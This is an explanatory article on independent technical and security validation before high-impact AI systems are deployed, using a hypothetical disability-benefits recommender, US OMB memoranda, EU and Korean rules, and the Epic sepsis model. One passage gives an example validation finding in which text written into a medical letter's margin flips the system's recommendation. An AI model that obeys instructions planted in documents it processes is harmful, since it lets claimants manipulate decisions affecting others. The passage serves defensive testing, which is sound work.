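# Independent technical and cybersecurity validation before high-impact AI systems are deployed

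## What a pre-deployment validation gate is

A pre-deployment validation gate is a point in an AI system's release that the system cannot pass until people who did not build it have tested it and a named official has approved its use in writing. Organisations mostly reserve such gates for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Software that scores applicants for public housing would normally count, but a spelling checker would not. The testers check whether the system does its job well enough for the people who will depend on it, and whether an attacker could manipulate it or extract data that should stay private. These two checks require different skills, so separate teams usually do them, and an official outside both teams makes the final decision.

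As a hypothetical example, suppose a government benefits office wants an AI system to read disability claims and recommend approval, refusal or closer review. The office handles 40,000 claims a year, 24,000 of them from eligible people. Before testing began, the office set a limit that the system may recommend refusal for at most 3% of eligible claimants, or 720 people a year. The unit responsible for the system then ran it on 2,000 past claims and reports that it agreed with the caseworkers on 1,880 of them, or 94%.

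### The terms

The unit in this example is the system owner, the person or unit responsible for building or buying the system and for its results. The 94% figure comes from the owner's self-assessment, which consists of the owner's own tests and a statement that the system meets the requirements. Independent validation is a check of whether the system is fit for its intended use, done by people who neither built it nor answer to those who did. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it matters because a data scientist who had no part in building the system but reports to the same director would find it awkward to tell that director to postpone the launch.

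Engineers verify a system by checking it against its written specification, and validate it by checking it against how people will actually use it. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? Suppose the specification for the benefits system calls for one of three recommendations on every claim, with a reason attached. A tester can verify in an afternoon that the system does this. Validation examines whether a caseworker can safely rely on those recommendations when someone's income is at stake. A system can meet its specification in full and still be unfit for use, for example because nobody who wrote the specification thought about handwritten medical notes. Usage varies between fields, and bank regulators call both kinds of check validation.

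Technical validation covers the data, the accuracy of the output, differences in error rates between groups of people, robustness to messy or unusual inputs, and how staff use the results. Security validation covers attack, manipulation and leakage. The two can overlap. For example, garbled text on a claim form is a robustness problem if a scanner garbled it, but a security problem if the claimant did it deliberately.

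Validators record what they discover as findings. A finding is a defect or gap, together with its severity and evidence that should let someone else reproduce the problem. For example, a tester might type an instruction into the margin of a medical letter, and the system might then recommend approving a claim that it would otherwise refuse. The finding would include the letter, both outputs and the version of the system. The owner repairs some defects and adds safeguards against others, such as requiring a caseworker to read every claim marked for refusal. Residual risk is the risk that remains after that work. It is never zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to deploy despite the residual risk. The deployment gate is the point in the release process after which nobody may deploy the system until that decision is on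 record.

### The sequence of steps

The first step is to decide whether the planned use is high-impact, since the gate applies only to high-impact uses. This is preferably done before there is a finished product to defend. The benefits office's use is clearly high-impact because a wrong refusal can leave a disabled person without income. The office classifies each use of a model separately, so it could use the same model to draft its newsletter without going through the gate.

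The owner then carries out its own assessment. It writes down the system's intended use, the people affected, the data behind the system and the limits it must meet, then runs its tests and states whether the system has met those limits. The limits need to be set before anyone sees the results, as the office did with its 3% ceiling, because a limit that the owner picks afterwards is likely to be just above whatever the system scored.

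At handover, the owner gives the validators the self-assessment, the documentation, access to the system, and a fixed version of it. The version must be fixed because if developers keep changing the model during testing, the test report will describe an outdated version.

The two validations can run side by side or one after the other. The technical team might take claims that the owner never used, establish which claimants were eligible, and count how many eligible claimants the system would refuse. The security team acts as a dishonest claimant or an outsider who wants other people's medical records. Both teams report their findings to the owner, who repairs what it can, and the teams then test the repairs. This can take more than one round because a repair that addresses one team's finding may invalidate the other team's results. For example, a filter that removes suspicious text from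 uploaded letters might also remove medical evidence, so the accuracy tests would have to be repeated.

The official then receives the findings, the owner's responses and an account of the residual risk, and may approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a cap on the number of claims it handles. After launch, the office monitors errors, complaints and attacks. The system goes back through the gate after any significant modification, meaning a change to the system or its use that makes earlier test results misleading.

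### Where the practice comes from

Missile and spacecraft programmes needed independent checks early because some flight software first runs under its full operating conditions in flight. A developer who misreads a requirement will write both the code and the test from that misreading, and the test will pass. US defence programmes therefore began to hire second contractors to analyse critical software separately, a practice known as independent verification and validation. NASA opened a facility for it in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, and traces the facility's origin to recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineering standard for the field, IEEE 1012, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Roughly, the reviewers form their own understanding of the problem, choose what to examine, and have a budget that the developer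 does not control.

Banks developed a similar arrangement for pricing and credit models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had seen decision makers rely on wrong price or exposure estimates, with serious consequences for their banks' profits and reputations. OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) described something very close to a deployment gate. It said that validators should document their tests and their reasons for calling a model valid, and that internal auditors should verify that no model enters production without the validation unit's formal approval. Vendor models also needed validation, since banks that validated them properly often found material errors. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) added the principle of "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence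 and influence, and told banks to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced this with a looser version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the deposit insurer. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the new guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices. Validation now "generally" comes before first use, with exceptions for circumstances such as an urgent business need, and the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

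Much of the vocabulary of risk acceptance comes from government computer security. In 1983 the US National Bureau of Standards published guidelines that split the approval of a sensitive computer system into certification, a technical evaluation of its safeguards, and accreditation, a manager's formal decision to let it run. The US government still separates these two steps, under different names. Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, requires government information systems to have an authorisation to operate. Assessors test the system's security controls and list the weaknesses. A senior official then reads the results and signs the authorisation, taking responsibility for the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

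These practices differ on who can stop a system from being deployed. Independent software reviewers in aerospace generally report problems and leave the decision to the programme. The OCC guidance of 2000 gave a bank's validators a veto. In security authorisation, an official who did not do the testing makes the decision and may approve a system despite known weaknesses. The US government's rules for AI take the same approach as security authorisation.

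### A US mandate: memorandum M-25-21

In April 2025, OMB set the current rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as memorandum M-25-21. It still appears to be the reference text, since the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no replacement up to late June 2026. In October, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had updated its AI directive with language that aligns with the memorandum.

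The memorandum's stricter rules apply to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a consequential decision. If the invented benefits office were a federal agency, OMB would presume its system to be high-impact, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes adjudicating requests for critical federal benefits.

Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in the real world. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system's development must review the assessment for concerns or gaps, and the person who accepts the risk must then sign. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model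 still has to test the system. OMB suggests sending queries to the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results, though the second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

OMB asks the independent reviewer to review the impact assessment, which is a document. The reviewer does not have to run the system or repeat any tests. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person accepting the risk, who has no duty to answer them. In the benefits office, a reviewer might write that the system's 94% agreement with caseworkers does not measure how many eligible people it would refuse. The official could read the comment and sign anyway, and the office would still have met the review requirement.

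The official who accepts the risk can also be close to the project. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to place risk acceptance at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. There is a reasonable case for this, since such officials know the work and will have to answer for a failure. But they are also likely to be the people who most want the system running. M-25-21 therefore requires less than full independent validation, though OMB calls the practices an initial baseline and encourages agencies to add their own.

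A signature under M-25-21 does not replace the system's security approval, called an authorisation to operate, and agencies must still follow Circular A-130 for their AI systems. The benefits office would need one approval for the information system and another for the use of AI within it.

Both the security assessment and the impact assessment could miss some attacks. Under OMB's memorandum, agencies should consider the risk that someone deliberately manipulates an AI system, for instance by causing it to misclassify an input, but not risks to the security and confidentiality of the data that trains the system or goes into it. A security assessment that concentrates on passwords, logging and software updates may not test whether the model can be tricked, while whoever writes the impact assessment may assume that the security office has tested this. OMB presumably saw that existing authorisation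 processes might not suit AI, since it tells agencies to update them where necessary.

### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

OMB's earlier memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was stricter about the independent check. The reviewing office had to examine both the impact assessment and the results of testing in a real-world context, and determine that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks. Agencies then had to build this evaluation into a release or oversight process, and OMB gave the authorisation to operate as an example. An agency could therefore hold a system at a single gate until both the security assessors and the AI reviewers had finished.

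The Trump administration wanted fewer such steps. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new policy promised that accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, stressed how much survived the change, including the waiver process. That seems broadly right, since testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight all carried over. But the independent check is weaker, because the reviewer no longer has to conclude that the system works and must only comment on an assessment of it.

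But reviewers under the older 2024 memorandum also worked from documents, and OMB did not require them to run their own tests. A reviewer in the benefits office would have seen how the owner arrived at 94%, which is valuable, but the evidence would still have been the owner's 2,000 claims, scored by the owner's method.

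## Why the owner's self-assessment is not enough

Validators who run their own tests can decide which cases to test, what counts as a right answer and which results to report. The table compares this validation with the owner's self-assessment, assuming an organisation sets up each one properly.

| | Self-assessment | Independent validation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The owner, usually working from the requirements it built to | The validators, who can add tests the owner did not expect |
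| Who holds the test data | The owner, who may have used the data many times during development | The validators, who keep at least some of it from the owner until testing ends |
| Who sees failures | The owner, who decides which ones to report | The validators, the owner and the approving official |
| Who can stop release | The owner, who also has the deadline to meet | The approving official and, in some organisations, the validators |
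| What it can show | That the system meets the owner's limits on the owner's data, and why it behaves as it does | Whether those results hold on new data and under a different idea of success |
| What it cannot show | Failures the owner never thought of or chose to leave out | That no serious defect remains, or that results will hold at a site nobody tested |

### Incentives to release

The owner has usually promised a launch date. Few owners will invent results to meet it, but every test involves judgment calls. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 2,000 test claims were hard to read, and 60 of the system's 120 disagreements with caseworkers came from those 100. The owner could argue that hard-to-read claims are a scanning problem and leave them out. Agreement would rise from 94% to almost 97% without anyone lying, but after launch the office would still receive claims like the ones left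 out.

Some of the best evidence on how incentives affect test results comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

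Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' earned more.

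The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of them near the end of the study. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

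Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the experiment. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

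The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. The experiment also differs from an AI owner's self-assessment because the Gujarat auditors were, at least formally, outsiders. An owner's own testers are even closer to the person who wants the launch, which suggests that the pressure on them is no weaker, though they have less opportunity to sell a favourable report. The findings are at least as awkward for supporters of independent validation, because Gujarat already had third-party checks, and these produced bad information until the experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

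### Shared blind spots

Honest testers also miss things, and people with similar training and information tend to miss the same things. A second check therefore adds much less when the second team is likely to miss what the first team missed.

Suppose the owner and the validators each miss a share q of serious defects. If their misses are unrelated, both miss q × q of them. If their misses have correlation r, the share that gets past both is:

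**q² + r·q(1−q)**

The correlation r is 0 when one side's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 when both sides miss the same defects. The term q(1−q) is the variance of a single outcome, scored 1 for a missed defect and 0 for a caught one. Multiplying it by r gives the extra overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a more general version that allows different miss rates for the two sides.

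With q at 20%, imagine a system with 100 serious defects. The owner misses 20 of them.

| Correlation r | Validators catch, of the 20 the owner missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

At a correlation of 1, the second check costs money and finds nothing new. A less skilled validator can be the better choice. One who misses half of all defects, independently of the owner, leaves 10 undiscovered, while a validator as skilled as the owner, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 12.

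Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling in which n reviewers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between reviewers. At r = 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two.

Nobody can look up r for a particular project, because defects that both sides miss go unrecorded. But it is probably above zero, even when the two teams have never met. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Separate teams can fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone and because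 any mistakes in a shared specification affect them all.

This matters more now that validators use language models to grade outputs and look for errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The 60% is not a value of r, because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

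Choosing a grading model from another developer should help, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors without removing the blind spot. So if the benefits system runs on a language model, a validation graded entirely by a second language model is weaker than it looks. People who know disability law should do at least some of the grading.

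### Tuning to known test data

Developers improve a system by repeatedly testing and changing it. After enough rounds, the score partly measures how well they have fitted the system to that test. Suppose the benefits office tried 20 versions, all of which would agree with caseworkers on 92% of claims in the long run. If their errors fell on different claims, the best of the 20 would score about 93% on the office's 2,000 claims by luck. The office would naturally pick that version and report that score.

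Developers know about this problem, and they usually address it by setting aside part of the data at the start and testing on it only at the end. That deals with luck, but not with faults that run through the whole dataset. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split can leave the same flaw in both parts. Suppose one regional office stamped its approved claims before scanning them. The system could learn to rely on the stamp and would do well on the held-out claims, because the approved ones have stamps too, but it could then misjudge new claims, which arrive without a stamp.

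*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six medical imaging models that researchers had tested on both their development data and independent data. All six did at least slightly worse on the independent data, and the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears. One fracture model, trained on younger patients, wrongly flagged many more people when researchers tested it on older ones. Some of that decline reflects the change in population rather than over-tuning to the development data, and the two are hard to separate. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know about the decline.

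### What outsiders cannot see

The official who signs the approval usually sees a summary, which can leave out what the decision depends on. The benefits office's 94%, for example, means that the system disagreed with caseworkers on 120 of the 2,000 test claims. If those 2,000 claims resemble the office's caseload, about 1,200 came from eligible people, and the office's 3% limit allows the system to refuse 36 of those. Anywhere from none to all of the 120 disagreements could be wrongful refusals, and the owner can check how many are, but the official cannot. The system may also have repeated caseworkers' own wrongful refusals among the 1,880 claims on which they agreed.

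Public test results for AI models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the tester allowed in the model's answers. On the 180 combinations that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings and outside testers gave only 17% of them on average.

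Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of comparable results from several organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Anyone can download and run open-weight language models, so their developers could easily invite outside tests, but *The novelty exposed* (2026) found a third-party evaluation in only eight of 40 technical reports.

Such gaps can come from differences in test set-up rather than dishonesty. *SafetyRepro* (2026) describes running one model on the same benchmark with three popular testing packages, keeping the stated settings the same, and getting scores up to 22 points apart. The packages differed in details such as how they worded the prompt and how they read the answer. A validator whose figure is far below the owner's should therefore compare the two set-ups before concluding anything about the system, which requires the owner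 to hand over the full details.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them of it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

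Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the chosen alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all sepsis cases) whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

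Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its model predicts the sepsis clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

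The benefits office made a similar choice when it measured agreement with caseworkers. An internal tester who accepted that measure could repeat the test perfectly and get 94% every time.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, objecting that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low alert threshold, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have given doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, although the threshold was within the range that Epic recommended. It does not explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which does not depend on a threshold.

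*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from later tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 falls within that range, so this time the test supported the developer's self-assessment.

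But the independent test also showed things that Epic's headline figure did not. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The good result also warrants some caution because all four systems had tuned the model first, and staff were already using its alerts, which may have influenced whom they tested and treated for sepsis.

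More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Hospitals had adopted it before anyone published an independent test of it, and removing a system that staff already use is harder than delaying its deployment.

### Developers' figures against independent re-tests

One notorious product does not show how often developers' figures are too high. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered every peer-reviewed outside test of Epic's prediction models they could find and compared the results with the company's own. The 22 studies covered over 2.3 million patients. For five models, there were enough studies to calculate an average.

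| Epic model | Epic's figure | Average in independent tests | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five independent averages are lower than Epic's, but by very different amounts. The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. For readmission, the difference is only 0.03 and the two uncertainty ranges meet at 0.73 after rounding, so it supports no firm conclusion. The gaps for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments are large enough to change a hospital's decision.

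Some of the outside tests were arguably unfair to Epic. One tried the readmission model only on patients receiving antibiotics by drip at home, and another was done at a Swiss hospital. Patel and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gaps, including over-tuning, different patients and changes over time, and say that none is unique to Epic. They also worry that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make the models look better than they are. It also seems possible that researchers are more likely to publish unfavourable results, because a famous product's failure makes a more interesting paper.

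Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine in one study of the first sepsis model. Even an honest average from Epic would have misled some of those hospitals, which is a reason to validate a system where people will use it as well as where it was built.

### The case for self-assessment

The owner knows far more about the system than any validator will learn in a few weeks. Epic developed and tested its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, about ten times as many as the Michigan team had. The benefits office's developers might remember that the scanning software changed in March and that letters from one hospital have been blurred ever since, but a validator may never hear about it. Outsiders can also set a system up badly and then blame it for the results. The 22-point spread in *SafetyRepro* shows how easily an innocent choice of software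 could lead to that mistake.

The owner also has to answer for the system's mistakes. If it wrongly refuses people, the owner handles the complaints, appeals and repair work, while the validators have moved on to another project. Outside approval can even weaken the owner's incentive to check carefully. An owner who expects validators to find the faults may look less hard, and can point to their report when something goes wrong.

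Self-assessment is also faster. An owner can test every change the same day, while independent validation can take weeks, and the delay can hurt the people validation is supposed to protect. Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office now wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants, or 100 people a month, and the new system would refuse 3%, or 60. For each month spent on validation, 40 more eligible people would be refused benefits. These are reasons some laws rely on self-assessment for many AI systems.

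Outside assessments can also be shallow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change what employers do. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who want more independence in AI audits, concede that a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", even if it is highly independent.

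These arguments make a good case for requiring a thorough self-assessment, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Knowing a system well does not help an owner who has chosen the wrong measure of success, and may make the mistake harder to notice. Owners are often held accountable only after the harm, if at all, because a disabled person whom the system wrongly refuses may never learn why. The argument from delay depends on the system's error rate being 3%, which the office does not yet know. If the true rate is 8%, 60 more people a month would lose their benefits under an early launch than if caseworkers kept making the decisions.

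It makes sense for the owner to do most of the testing. It runs the broad set of tests, repeats them after every change, and hands over the settings and failures along with the scores, including results from versions it abandoned. Validators have less time and should spend it where the owner's knowledge helps least. They can check the few results on which the approval depends, using data the owner has never used. They can also question the measure of success, which in the benefits office means having specialists decide afresh who was eligible in a sample of claims instead of trusting the caseworkers' old decisions.

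Validators also need to decide when to read the self-assessment. Reading it helps them find defects, because it explains how the system works, but it also draws their attention to the risks the owner has already considered. In the formula, reading it lowers q and raises r. A simple precaution is for validators to learn what the system is for and write down how they think it could fail before they read the self-assessment. They can then start by testing any failures on their list that the owner never tested.

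## Deciding which systems must be validated

A large organisation may run hundreds of AI systems and employ only a few people who can test them properly, so it has to decide which ones must be validated. If it wrongly labels a system harmless, nobody will validate that system. The system's owner usually proposes the label because it knows the use best, but it also has the most to gain from avoiding months of testing. Somebody outside the project should therefore check the label and the reasons for it.

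### Describing the use

The owner first writes down which decision or action the system affects. For the benefits system, a useful description is "recommends whether to approve, refuse or look more closely at a disability claim". "Supports claims processing" is also true, but a reader could not tell from it that anyone's income is at stake.

The next entries cover who could be harmed, how badly, and whether the harm could be undone. For example, a claimant who wins an appeal may get the missing payments back, but not the flat they were evicted from while they waited.

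Then comes how far staff rely on the output. In the benefits office, the number of wrongful refusals that reach claimants each year is:

**eligible claims × share wrongly marked for refusal × (1 − share of those errors that caseworkers catch)**

At the office's limit of 720 wrongly marked claims a year, 360 people lose their benefits if caseworkers catch half of the errors, and 648 do if they catch a tenth. The office doesn't know before testing how many errors caseworkers will catch, so it is safer to classify the system on the assumption that they will catch none.

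The last entry is what the system can access or change. A tool that can open every medical file or send money, even if its task sounds clerical, can do much more damage when it fails than one that only reads public guidance.

### The "principal basis" test

Under memorandum M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. OMB lists six groups of them:

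- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure and public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property

The word "a" suggests that an output can qualify even when the official also has other evidence. OMB doesn't define "principal", though, and most disputes are about that word.

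OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, decisions on critical federal benefits, and hiring for federal jobs. The presumption is slightly circular, because it covers AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and an agency can rebut it by showing that its AI does not. To do so, an official must send a written determination to the agency's chief AI officer, who doesn't have to approve it but can overrule it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as the law allows. A use outside the 15 categories can still meet the definition of high-impact, but an agency that decides otherwise doesn't have to record its reasons.

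The hardest cases are those in which a person makes the final decision. OMB says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI can be part of a process in a category presumed to be high-impact without being a principal basis for the result. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, tried to reconcile these two statements. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) makes the answer depend on what actually justifies the decision. If an official reviews the applicant's documents independently and bases the decision on them, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure.

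Under this test, OPM concludes that screening résumés, recommending which applicants to reject, and even ranking candidates are not typically high-impact if its conditions hold. One condition is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone. That is difficult to know without testing, but a system that is not high-impact is exempt from OMB's requirement to test before deployment. OPM partly makes up for this by asking for accuracy checks on samples of résumé-screening results, but it does not ask for an independent reviewer.

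Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he says that AI recommendations about a candidate will "pretty logically" greatly influence who gets the job, yet agencies could use them without the minimum safeguards. OPM's test is sensible, but it depends on how officials behave after launch, and an agency must classify the system before then.

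### Pilots

Agencies can also run a pilot without following all the minimum practices if they meet OMB's conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption is reasonable because an agency often can't learn how a system performs in real conditions without trying it. But OMB doesn't limit how many people a pilot can affect or how many months it can last, and a refusal during a pilot harms a claimant as much as one after it. The benefits office could gather evidence while avoiding most of this risk by running the system for three months with caseworkers deciding claims as before and never seeing its recommendations.

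### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" in two ways. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

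The provider, usually the company that developed the system, classifies it according to its intended purpose. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does more than prepare for an assessment, and one that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's health, work or finances. A tool that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk in the EU, even with the kind of human review that can take it out of the US category.

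This reading draws on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

None of the duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses. For AI in regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

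The transition rules favor systems launched before the start date. A high-risk system already in service on that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So a European benefits office that launched a system in November 2027 could have well over two years to comply, while one that launched a month later would have to comply from the first day.

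The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer includes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A provider that uses one of the four exemptions must still document its reasoning and register the system publicly. But the public entry no longer has to summarize the grounds for the exemption, so outsiders will find it harder to spot weak justifications. US agencies have to publish theirs.

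### South Korea's category

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact", but defines it differently. The AI must be able to significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, loan screening, and public bodies' decisions about eligibility for services. The definition has no "principal basis" test, so an owner can't avoid the category simply by arguing that the output was one influence among several.

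AI businesses must check in advance whether their systems are high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Confirmation should help with borderline cases, though the ministry can only judge the use that the business describes.

### Three systems classified

The benefits recommender is easy to classify because OMB presumes such systems to be high-impact and caseworkers may follow its advice without rereading the file. The office could in theory argue that its caseworkers decide each claim independently, but it would need evidence that it doesn't have before launch. In the EU, the system is on the list of high-risk uses and evaluates individuals' health, so no exemption applies.

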